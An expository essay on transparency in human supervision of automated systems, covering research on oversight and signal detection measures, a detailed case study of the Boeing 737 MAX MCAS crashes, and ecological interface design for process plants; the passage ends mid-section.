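# Transparency as a means of human oversight of automated systems

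## Human supervision of automation and three accounts of transparency

In human supervision of automation, a machine carries out a task while a person watches, ready to correct, override or stop it. Operators supervise the control systems of power plants, pilots supervise autopilots, and caseworkers supervise software that sorts benefit claims. Engineers call this supervisory control. The person sets the machine's goals, monitors how it runs, diagnoses trouble, steps in when necessary and learns from what happened. Lawyers and AI researchers more often use the term human oversight, for the person's work.

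Transparency here means making a system's inputs, workings, outputs or limits observable to a person. Designers and regulators often prescribe it to correct weak supervision. They expect a supervisor who can see what the machine is doing to understand it, notice its errors and act in time. This depends on how people behave, so they can be wrong even when the display is accurate and complete.

A person supervising an automated system can be in the loop or on the loop. A person in the loop must approve each action before it takes effect, as when an admissions committee receives a program's ranking of applicants and then decides whom to admit. A person on the loop monitors a machine that acts without waiting for approval, and intervenes when necessary, as the safety driver of a self-driving test car does.

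Human review can become a formality, though. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS argues that if a person approves an output mainly because a computer produced it, the decision is in effect automatic, and the organisation should supervise the tool as if it ran alone.

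### The work that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic account of why supervising automation is so hard. Writing mainly about process plants, Bainbridge argued that designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must also check that the automatic system is working properly and take over when it is not.

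Monitoring an automated process does not maintain the skills needed to take it over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. Because manual skills fade without use, an experienced operator may perform like a novice after a long period of monitoring, and may have to do so when something has already broken and the job demands more skill than usual. Knowledge of the process fades too. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervisor who must respond quickly to an alarm does not have that time. There was also concern that the people then monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience.

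Monitoring is also unreliable, since vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The deeper difficulty is that engineers install the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors. The person therefore has what Bainbridge called an "impossible task", since they cannot check the computer's decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

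The paper treats better displays as a partial remedy, because operators will not watch a screen if the control system behind it almost never fails. It also suggests a period of hands-on control in every shift, simulator practice, and computers that make decisions by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even if this makes them less efficient. The last suggestion is an early argument for transparency, and it is demanding because it requires changing the machine as well as the screen.

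*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on plant experience and other people's studies. Psychologists later tested its central prediction. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is, with height standing for the degree of automation. Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry it out. The degree rises as the machine takes on later stages or needs less from the person within any stage.

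The evidence comes from a meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Wickens and three colleagues. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and computed a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved (an average tau of +0.51 over 16 experiments), but performance after a breakdown, when people had to resume the task by hand, got worse (−0.34 over nine). Situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next, also declined (−0.29 over eleven). This last result is shaky, because four of the eleven experiments found no effect and two found the opposite.

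The sharpest pattern came from six experiments that compared machines that only analyse information with machines that also choose the action. In this comparison, the correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance rose to +0.68, while the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The team made the comparison after the fact, with little data. They also used ranks and included only statistically significant differences, so the analysis shows the direction of the trade-off but little about its size. Most of the participants were students.

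In one of the experiments behind the lumberjack comparison, participants moved a simulated NASA robot arm by hand, with an orange line showing the correct path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. The first six trials went perfectly. On the seventh, the coordinates were wrong, the line led into a table, and the proximity warning also failed. The autopilot gave the best results in the first six trials but the worst in the seventh. The line alone helped in the first six and did little harm in the seventh.

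The meta-analysis found no relation between the type of display and how far performance fell. The team did not conclude that displays don't help, because with so few studies they had little power to detect an effect. That seems right, but support for transparency has to come from other evidence.

### From disclosure to intervention

According to Wickens, people handle an automated system's first failure badly because they don't notice it, don't understand what the system was doing, or have lost the skill to take over. Transparency could fix the first two problems without giving up the benefits of automation.

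The test used 48 participants with air traffic control experience. A computer aid advised them how to keep aircraft apart, at first without error. Then it recommended a manoeuvre that would send one aircraft into the path of another. An ordinary radar screen shows traffic from above and gives a poor sense of height. Half of the participants also had a side view showing altitudes, and they coped with the first failure much better than the others. They also did better on questions about the state of the airspace, such as a flight's relative altitude. This is good evidence that a display can help people cope when automation fails, but weaker evidence for explaining algorithms, because the side view showed where the aircraft were and nothing about how the aid reached its advice.

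The case for transparency assumes that someone discloses information and that the supervisor notices it, understands it, uses it to detect that a particular output is wrong, and then intervenes in a way that changes the outcome. Each of these five steps has failed in practice. If each succeeded 90% of the time, given success at the step before, all five would succeed about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

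Disclosure can fail even when nobody hides anything. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller compensates for a developing fault, so the readings stay normal until the trend is beyond control. The obstacles with large language models are size and secrecy. Liao and Wortman Vaughan wrote in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) that no technique at the time fully explained the reasoning behind such a model's output, and that companies kept most of the powerful models proprietary.

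Putting more information on a dashboard doesn't help a person who isn't looking at it. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board also faulted Uber for inadequate measures to detect distracted drivers.

People need training to understand the output of an automated system. Courts in the Basque Country use a scale called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. Judges and police officers could see the score, but according to the EDPS, they reportedly often lacked the training to interpret it and in some instances followed it without critical evaluation.

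A supervisor can understand how a system generally works and still miss the case where it goes wrong. This is the EDPS's main objection to explainable AI, meaning methods for making a model's outputs intelligible. It argues that explanations tend to clarify routine decisions but may not expose a model's limits in unusual ones, where supervision matters most. A coherent explanation can even make a flawed model seem credible. The output itself also biases supervision, because a person who has just seen a high risk score pays more attention to information that fits it.

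A supervisor who has spotted an error may still be unable to act on it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims from 2016 to 2019, staff had the power and the understanding to stop a wrongful debt notice, but management rewarded them for the number of notices they processed. A better display would probably not have fixed either problem.

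### Conditions for effective oversight

These failures suggest asking what a supervisor needs besides information. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a paper by computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. A person is effective at it, they propose, if and only if four conditions hold:

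- Causal power: the person can change what the system does, or at least what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work is a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a hopelessly dull job may prevent.
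- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, and has no conflicting interest that wins out.

In their view, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so they also express effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This implies that an organisation cannot fairly blame a supervisor who never had the power or the knowledge to prevent the harm.

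Of the conditions in this scheme, transparency can improve only epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues tabulate sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, and fourteen of them affect epistemic access, including training, expertise, time pressure and fatigue. Only two, an understandable system and interpretable inputs and outputs, are transparency in the ordinary sense. The scheme's weakness is that it defines its conditions in terms of success. A supervisor has epistemic access when they know *enough*, and how much is enough depends on the context. The conditions are useful for working out why oversight failed, but not for predicting whether a given display will make it succeed.

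*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on these conditions and is closer to a procedure. Its framework, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar, treats oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Monitoring requires that the right information is available and that overseers detect it and interpret it correctly. Intervention requires people who are able to act and an action that is feasible. These requirements are nearly the same as the chain from disclosure to intervention. Intentions, which were a separate condition in the 2024 paper, are now included as "willingness", one part of being able to act.

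The larger change is in who oversees the system. The 2024 conditions describe one person, whereas Gaube and colleagues divide the work among several layers. A radiologist corrects individual reports, a developer watches for a decline in accuracy over months, and a compliance officer can demand retraining. They also separate three levels of ambition, and a display might serve one but not another. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the machine fails. In error detection, the person must find wrong outputs and override them. In synergy, the person and machine together must outperform either alone.

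They write that transparency may be a prerequisite for effective oversight, but that neither transparency nor explanation guarantees real understanding or reliable intervention. They tried out their planning template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, where it revealed some problems. In the hiring case, for example, two overseers might each leave the job to the other. This shows that the template helps people think through an oversight arrangement, but nobody measured whether people found more errors afterwards.

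### What the supervisor lacks

Neither framework specifies which information a designer should disclose. Zou and Borst (2025), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, identify three accounts of transparency in the research literature and base their own taxonomy for drone traffic control on them. All three accounts are meant to support human supervision, but they differ on what the supervisor lacks.

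On the user-centred account, supervisors lack the right information in a form they can use. Designers should therefore fit what they show to the supervisor's task, skill, preferences and limited attention, and often present it in steps to avoid overwhelming the supervisor.

The model-centred account comes from explainable AI. On this view, supervisors do not know how the algorithm gets from its inputs to its outputs, and transparency should show them. Some researchers build models that people can follow directly. Others use post hoc explanations, in which a separate method explains an output after the model has produced it. Two well-known post hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a particular output.

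The ecology-centred account comes from ecological interface design, an approach to display design that dates from around 1990. According to this account, supervisors lack a view of the work domain, meaning the physical laws, rules and purposes that limit which solutions are possible, whoever proposes them. Zou and Borst give the example of a drone's battery. A screen can show the remaining charge as a battery symbol, or it can show the area the drone can still reach on the map. The second display lets a supervisor see at a glance whether a planned route is feasible.

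Zou and Borst connect the accounts in a triangle whose corners are the person, the machine and the work domain, with the interface as the bridge between person and machine. Studying the machine shows what there is to reveal about it, studying the person shows how to convey it, and studying the work domain shows the limits that bind both. This is a sensible guide for designers, and one screen can draw on all three corners. But the accounts also imply different explanations of why supervisors miss errors, and a display that addresses one cause may not address another. A full record of how a route planner searched for its answer may leave a supervisor unsure whether the battery will last. Showing the reachable area answers that question but does not explain why the planner preferred this route to another. The side view in the air traffic experiment belongs with the ecology-centred account, even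 though Wickens describes transparency mainly as explaining what automation is doing and why.

Liao and Wortman Vaughan distinguish functional from mechanistic understanding, a distinction that cuts across these accounts. Functional understanding is knowing what a system can do and where its limits lie, and mechanistic understanding is knowing how its parts and processes produce the result. The model-centred account aims at mechanistic understanding, but a supervisor deciding whether to accept an output may find functional understanding more useful. Liao and Wortman Vaughan also define transparency as *enabling* people to form an appropriate understanding. This definition partly answers the question of whether transparency helps, because a display that leaves its audience confused does not count as transparent. Defining transparency as making things observable leaves the question open.

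### Measuring whether supervision improved

Researchers measure situation awareness by asking people about the current state of the task, as in the question about a flight's altitude. Such questions test noticing and understanding. They don't show whether the person would catch an error, and for that the usual yardstick is appropriate reliance: accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance. Two rates capture this:

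- hit rate (H) = right advice that the person accepts ÷ all right advice
- correct rejection rate = wrong advice that the person rejects ÷ all wrong advice

The false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that is not rejected, F = 1 − correct rejection rate. The name is awkward because a "false alarm" here means accepting wrong advice.

The two rates mix up two different things. A person may accept more right advice because they have become better at telling right from wrong, or because they have become readier to say yes to everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates the two. It assumes that each piece of advice gives the person some inner impression of how sound it is, and that the person accepts whatever passes a certain cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from right advice and the average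 impression from wrong advice, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the cut-off from the neutral point midway between those averages. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.8) ≈ 0.84. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell right advice from wrong. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it.

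In a hypothetical case, a machine gives 100 pieces of advice, 75 right and 25 wrong. A person judges the advice once with the ordinary screen and once with an extra display meant to make the machine transparent.

| | Without the display | With the display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts right advice (out of 75) | 60 | 68 |
| Rejects wrong advice (out of 25) | 15 | 15 |
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
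| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.10 | 1.57 |
| Response bias, c | −0.29 | −0.53 |

For the first column, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25, which gives a d′ of about 1.10 and a c of about −0.29. With the display, z(68/75) is 1.32 and z(0.40) is unchanged, so d′ rises to about 1.57 and c falls to about −0.53.

With the display, sensitivity rises by almost half, and the person makes 83 correct decisions out of 100 instead of 75. The entire gain comes from accepting good advice that the person used to reject. The person still accepts ten wrong pieces of advice, the same number as before. The display is a success by most standards, and it is useful if the aim is to get more out of the machine, but it does not help the person catch more of the machine's errors.

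The shift in c occurred because right advice now makes a stronger impression, not because the display made the person more trusting. The person treats wrong advice exactly as before, so the cut-off has stayed put relative to the wrong advice while the neutral point has moved away from it. The extra sensitivity could have gone into catching errors. Had c stayed at −0.29 while d′ rose to 1.57, the person would have rejected about 17 of the 25 wrong pieces. With no bias at all, they would have rejected about 20, but also about 16 of the right ones. A display can therefore make it possible to catch more errors, while the person's habits of accepting advice direct the whole gain into accepting more right advice.

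The remedy for poor detection depends on whether sensitivity or bias is at fault. Stanislaw and Todorov cite factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. This usually happens because their bias changes, rather than because fatigue makes them see less well. That finding has led to remedies that would not work if the inspectors' sensitivity had declined.

Some studies reverse these labels. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs as a signal detection problem. If the error is the signal, a "hit" means catching a wrong output and a "false alarm" means rejecting a right one. In the invented case, d′ would keep its value and c would change sign. Anyone comparing studies has to check which convention applies, because a high hit rate may mean that people caught errors or that they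 accepted good advice.

These measures have limits. Sensitivity is free of bias only if the impressions from right and wrong advice both follow a normal curve with the same spread. Researchers cannot test that assumption with accept-or-reject data alone, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal spread as especially doubtful. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes z infinite, so researchers have to adjust the counts first. Wrong advice is also usually scarce. With only 25 wrong pieces, one extra rejection changes the correct rejection rate by four percentage points, so an experiment with a fairly reliable machine measures how people treat its good advice much more precisely than whether they catch its mistakes.

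## The Boeing 737 MAX: an automatic function the pilots could not see

Some automation failures are too rare to capture in experiments, so researchers learn about them mainly from accidents. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 are an unusually well-documented case. *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020) outlines both. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. In both cases, a false sensor reading activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic function that repeatedly pushed the nose down and that the Lion Air pilots did not know existed.

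### What MCAS did

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward and higher on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Boeing wanted pilots to switch from the previous model without simulator training, so it added MCAS to make the MAX feel and pitch like the older aircraft, as Barshi, Degani and colleagues, a team that includes NASA researchers, explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* (2023).

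MCAS acted on the horizontal stabiliser, a large movable surface on the tail. Pilots adjust it so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column, which they call trimming. They usually do this with thumb switches that run an electric motor. Several automatic functions run the same motor. MCAS worked in four steps:

1. Sensor input: a vane on each side of the aircraft measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS used only one of the two vanes on any given flight.
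2. Trigger: MCAS started when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle exceeded a threshold that depended on speed.
3. Action: the motor moved the stabiliser nose down at 0.27 degrees a second. At low speed it could move 2.5 degrees, which takes about nine seconds.
4. Repetition: a pilot could stop the movement with the thumb switches, but that also reset the function. If the vane still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS trimmed again, with no limit on the number of repeats.

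MCAS also changed what happened when a pilot pulled back on the column. On the previous model, pulling against the trim tripped a switch under the cockpit floor and stopped the trim motor. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing made it disable that switch. In a second paper, *Models of Human-Automation Systems*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues point out that no display showed which system was trimming. Pulling back would stop the autopilot's trim but not MCAS's, so a pilot could not predict whether it would work.

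### What the crews saw, heard and felt

Lion Air's engineers had replaced the left vane the day before the accident. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it, according to the official findings reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The flight recorder logged the difference between the two vanes during the take-off run, but nothing in the cockpit showed it.

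As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker, which loudly rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started and continued for most of the flight. Within ten seconds the first officer noticed a message that the two airspeed readings disagreed. A similar message about altitude followed, when the captain's display showed 340 feet and the first officer's showed 570. The faulty vane had caused all these warnings. MCAS had not yet acted because the flaps were still extended, and it first moved the stabiliser about two minutes after the stick shaker began.

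This timing supports the finding by Barshi and colleagues that the pilots' confusion began before MCAS activated. They argue that fear probably reduced the pilots' ability to reason through the problem. The captain asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed and got no response, and the first officer later had trouble finding the checklist. Stress is a plausible explanation, but the Indonesian investigators, whose findings are reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, also noted weaknesses in handling, checklists and communication that had already shown up in training.

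When MCAS started, the pilots felt the column pull forward and could see two wheels beside their seats turning, as they do whenever the stabiliser moves. But the wheels also turn during normal climbs, when an older function called speed trim adjusts the stabiliser, so the pilots could not identify the cause from the wheels alone.

After MCAS first activated, the captain extended the flaps again, which happened to disable it. Barshi and colleagues write that the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out. Less than three minutes later the flaps were fully retracted again, and the voice recorder captured no discussion of it. MCAS resumed trimming the nose down, and each time the captain trimmed it back up. After 21 activations he handed control to the first officer without mentioning the trimming. In the last minute, MCAS trimmed down for more than twenty seconds in total,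 while the first officer trimmed up for about ten.

Neither the manuals nor the training covered MCAS. Boeing expected pilots to treat any unwanted trim as a "runaway stabiliser", a known failure with a memorised procedure that ends in switching off the trim motor. Another Lion Air crew had done this on the same aircraft the previous evening, with the same stick-shaker warning and no knowledge of MCAS. It took them three minutes and forty seconds to recognise the problem. It helped that an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned them that the aircraft was diving, and that the captain knew about the new vane. The crew left the stick shaker and the procedure out of the aircraft's log, so neither the engineers in Jakarta nor the next crew knew what had happened.

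Flight 302 began in much the same way. The *Final Report* (2022) of Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) describes a stick shaker that started just after take-off and four nose-down movements that the crew had not commanded. But these pilots should have known more, because Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all operators of the MAX four months earlier, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Barshi and colleagues write only that the crew "supposedly" knew about it. The pilots switched off the trim motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

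The EAIB blamed the crash of flight 302 on MCAS and the false reading. US and French investigators criticised its report, a split among safety authorities that AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) calls rare. Whatever share of the blame belongs to the crew, this crash is harder to reconcile with the view that the main problem was missing information.

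### The accidents as a failure of transparency

Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe (2022), in *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, call the accidents a catastrophic failure of transparency. They had set out the argument in more detail in a report for the nuclear industry, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020). They point out that engineers use the word "transparency" for two opposite things. "Seeing-into" transparency makes a machine's workings observable, while "seeing-through" transparency makes the machine so unobtrusive that people seem to be acting directly on the task. Boeing chose seeing-through transparency for MCAS because it assumed that MCAS would never need a pilot's help.

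There is good evidence that Boeing deliberately left pilots uninformed about MCAS. Boeing considered a warning light for MCAS failures, then merged it with the one for speed trim. In emails, developers and the regulator discussed removing MCAS from the flight crew manual. Minutes of a Boeing meeting record a warning that calling MCAS a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact".

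The light would probably not have saved either flight. It was meant to show that MCAS had failed, not that it was active. In both accidents MCAS responded to a high reading as its designers had programmed it to, so the light might well have stayed off.

Skraaning and colleagues don't think designers should reveal everything. Electronic stability control in cars saves many lives even though drivers aren't shown how it works, and too many indications can overload an operator. They even speculate that a hidden MCAS might have been safe with several sensors, better maintenance and a less confusing cockpit. If that is right, hiding MCAS was one cause among several. They overstate their case when they write that pilots had no way to infer its behaviour, since the previous Lion Air crew inferred enough to stop it. Their criticism of the manuals is stronger, because describing MCAS there would not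 have taken any of the pilots' attention in flight.

### What each account would have put in the cockpit

On the user-centred account, the pilots needed a short notice that MCAS was trimming nose down, with its purpose and how to turn it off. This would have addressed the problem that the trim wheel left unsolved, and Barshi and colleagues suggest a prominent indication of this kind. But it would have competed for attention with the stick shaker and several other alerts. The wording would also have mattered a great deal. A message such as "stall protection active" would have matched the stick shaker's warning, and the pilots might have taken two warnings from the same faulty vane as independent evidence of a stall.

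A model-centred display would have shown the rule and its inputs: autopilot off, flaps up, angle of attack above the threshold. From this, the Lion Air captain could have understood why extending the flaps stopped MCAS, and kept them extended. This supports explaining the algorithm, but pilots who have learned the three-part rule on the ground don't need to work it out while the column is shaking.

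The sensor value would have been more useful in flight. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (Van Paassen, Landman et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical person watching the input signals to MCAS. From the start of the flight, this person would have seen a reading that indicated a stall, even though the aircraft was accelerating and climbing normally. Someone who knew how aircraft fly would have concluded that the sensor was wrong.

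That inference requires both the reading and the state of the aircraft, and a display designed on the ecology-centred account would show them together. In steady flight, the angle of attack is roughly the aircraft's pitch minus its angle of climb. About two and a half minutes after take-off, the Lion Air aircraft was pitched up 3 degrees and was climbing at about 1,500 feet a minute at a little over 300 knots. Its angle of climb was therefore between 2 and 3 degrees, and its true angle of attack was close to zero. Sixteen seconds earlier, the left vane had read 18 degrees and the right vane −3. A display that plotted these values together would have shown at once that the left vane was the one to distrust.

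Boeing had designed a cruder version of this, a message reading "AOA DISAGREE" that appeared when the readings from the two vanes differed by at least 10 degrees for ten seconds. The message was supposed to be standard, but a software mistake made it work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About a fifth of airlines had bought the indicator, and Lion Air was not one of them. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled the fix for 2020.

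The AOA DISAGREE message would not have shown the pilots which vane was wrong, and its checklist contained no actions for them to take. It might have helped more on the ground, because its troubleshooting steps included testing the vane's values. The engineers in Jakarta followed the steps for the altitude warning, which did not include that test.

Of the three, the ecology-centred display seems the most promising for Lion Air, because it could have helped during the two minutes before MCAS acted. The pilots would still have needed the notice, because they could have known that the vane was wrong without knowing that a hidden function was using it to move the stabiliser.

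### Authority, the sensor and time

Other explanations put less weight on what the pilots could see. In a talk on AI agents, the safety researcher Woods (2025) revisits Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which cannot tell whether their model of the world is the world they are in. Woods and Sidney Dekker describe such automation as "strong and wrong". MCAS fits the description well. Pushing the nose down is the right response to a stall, but MCAS could not check whether the aircraft was stalling. It was also silent. Better displays could have remedied that, but they would not have reduced its power to keep moving the stabiliser.

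Barshi and colleagues explain that repeated MCAS activations, as on Flight 302, could move the stabiliser so far that neither the column nor the manual trim wheel could stop the dive. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the pilots then had too little causal power, however good their epistemic access. The column's effect on trim was also inconsistent. Pushing it forward always stopped nose-up trim, but pulling it back did not always stop nose-down trim. Barshi and colleagues think this asymmetry would confuse pilots even if a display showed when MCAS was active.

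The simplest explanation of the crashes is that the function relied on a single sensor, and a display is a poor remedy for that. A pilot shown both readings has to compare them, perhaps while frightened, and software can do this faster. A false reading was not hard to foresee, since Boeing had records of 25 stick shaker activations around take-off on 737s over 17 years, most of them caused by faulty vanes.

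The design passed certification after Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a category that did not require the more detailed failure analyses. Boeing's simulator tests covered a movement of 0.6 degrees but not the full 2.5, and left out the false reading that would trigger MCAS. Van Paassen and colleagues note that the designers expected pilots to use the runaway procedure, but the same fault set off many alarms that kept the pilots busy. Fuller disclosure to the regulator might have corrected Boeing's analysis, but greater transparency to the pilots through a cockpit display could not have.

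Time limited how much any display could have helped. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a change in flight condition within three seconds, but the crew that survived needed more than three minutes to work out what was wrong. On flight 610, there was time for better information to help at least until the captain handed over control, after which the first officer had one minute. The pilots of flight 302 had six minutes in all, and the longer the stabiliser stayed out of position, the less they could do with any new information.

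Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24, while Boeing changed the aircraft. Van Paassen and colleagues write that MCAS now acts only if the two vanes agree to within 5.5 degrees, and only once for each episode of high angle of attack. The first condition removes the dependence on a single vane, and the second stops the movements from accumulating. Boeing also undertook to make the AOA DISAGREE message work on every MAX before the aircraft returned to service. That changed what pilots see, but the two software conditions protect a crew even if nobody notices the message.

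## Process-plant displays that show the plant's constraints

The display imagined for Lion Air, which shows a vane's reading alongside the aircraft's pitch and climb for comparison, uses a method engineers developed for nuclear and chemical plants. Jens Rasmussen and colleagues at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark began the research in the 1960s, and Rasmussen and Kim Vicente later turned it into ecological interface design. The word "ecological" comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who studied how people and animals see what their surroundings allow them to do. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) explain in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* that the method starts from the environment of the work, while other design methods start from the user or the task.

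### Events that no designer foresaw

Rasmussen reviewed 29 serious cases in the nuclear industry and 100 accidents in air transport. The errors behind them arose when operators met unfamiliar situations that the designers had not or could not have foreseen. Experienced operators could often make up for a poor display when a plant was running normally.

Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, sort events by who has prepared for them. Operators handle familiar events from experience. For rare events that the designers anticipated, the plant has procedures or automatic protection. Operators have to improvise when events occur that nobody anticipated. Designers cannot eliminate such events, because they plan only for scenarios they judge likely and severe enough to matter, and that sample always leaves something out.

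Designers usually chose what to display by listing events and working out what information an operator would need to diagnose each one, a method that cannot cover events missing from the list.

Vicente and Rasmussen propose describing the plant by the relations that hold between its variables when it works properly, which they call constraints. For instance, water that enters a tank must either leave it or raise the level. A fault changes how the plant is put together or how it functions, so at least one constraint stops holding, and finding the fault means noticing which one. A short list of constraints can cover more faults than anyone could list. A tank can leak in countless places and for countless reasons, but every leak disturbs the same relation between inflow, outflow and level.

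Nobody knows in advance which constraint will fail, so the display has to show every constraint that matters to the plant's goals. It also has to show every variable in each constraint, because an operator who sees the inflow and the level but not the outflow cannot tell whether the constraint holds. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that the argument identifies only what information would be enough in principle.

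### From purpose to physical form

To find the constraints, designers draw up an abstraction hierarchy, which describes the plant at several levels, from its purpose to its physical parts. Process plants usually need five levels, though other kinds of work may need more or fewer. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, applied the method to DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a simulated plant in which two streams of water feed two heated reservoirs. The operator controls six valves, two pumps and two heaters.

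| Level | What it describes | In DURESS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional purpose | What the plant is for | Keep one reservoir at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C, and supply the water that users demand |
| Abstract function | Flows and stores of mass, energy or value | Mass and energy entering, staying in and leaving each reservoir |
| Generalised function | Standard processes that produce those flows | Adding, heating, storing and removing water |
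| Physical function | Components, their settings and connections | Valves, pumps, heaters and reservoirs |
| Physical form | Appearance and location | Where the components are and what they look like |

Adjacent levels are linked as means and ends. The level above gives the reason for a thing, and the level below gives the ways of achieving it. A heater exists to supply heat, and the plant needs heat to keep its energy balance at the desired temperature. The same structure can save effort when repairing a television, because someone who knows that the power supply has failed can ignore every component that doesn't serve it.

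The links also show side effects. Either stream can feed either reservoir, so an operator who changes a valve to fill one may starve the other. This side effect comes from how the designers laid out the pipes, which also lets one stream take over if the other fails. Other side effects would occur with any layout. For example, temperature depends on how much energy each kilogram of water holds, so changing the volume can change the temperature.

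A conventional diagram of DURESS shows the goals and the components but leaves out the two levels between them. An operator can see that the temperature is wrong and that a valve is half open, but must work out the connection unaided. Vicente and Rasmussen compare operating from a conventional control room, where each sensor has its own indicator, to tying a shoe by typing commands to two robot arms while watching fifteen dials that show the positions of the arms, the laces and the shoe. The dials show the necessary data, but in a form that makes the task much harder.

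### Skills, rules and knowledge

The hierarchy determines what to show. To decide how to show it, Vicente and Rasmussen relied on Rasmussen's distinction between three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is practised movement that needs little conscious thought, such as playing a familiar passage of music. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a cue and takes the action that normally follows. In knowledge-based behaviour, a person reasons from an understanding of how the system works. This reasoning is slow and error-prone, but people need it when something new happens.

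People, including experts, avoid knowledge-based reasoning when they can. In one experiment that Vicente and Rasmussen describe, control engineers tended to treat a process as if it were physically arranged the way the screen drew it. In another, people who used a diagram to estimate the causes of a failure neglected any cause it omitted. Technical experts did the same, and telling people to consider missing causes only partly helped. A third experiment, on management decisions, found that people with an incomplete diagram did worse than people with no diagram. For transparency in general, this means that partial disclosure can do harm.

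In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators relied on a familiar cue that had stopped being valid. They judged how much water the reactor's cooling loop contained from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the loop. This normally worked, but when the water began to boil and pockets of steam formed, the level no longer tracked the amount of water. The operators kept using it and believed that the pressuriser held a great deal of water when it was mainly full of steam. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that the control room should have shown directly that the coolant had reached boiling conditions.

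Their three design principles each support one kind of behaviour:

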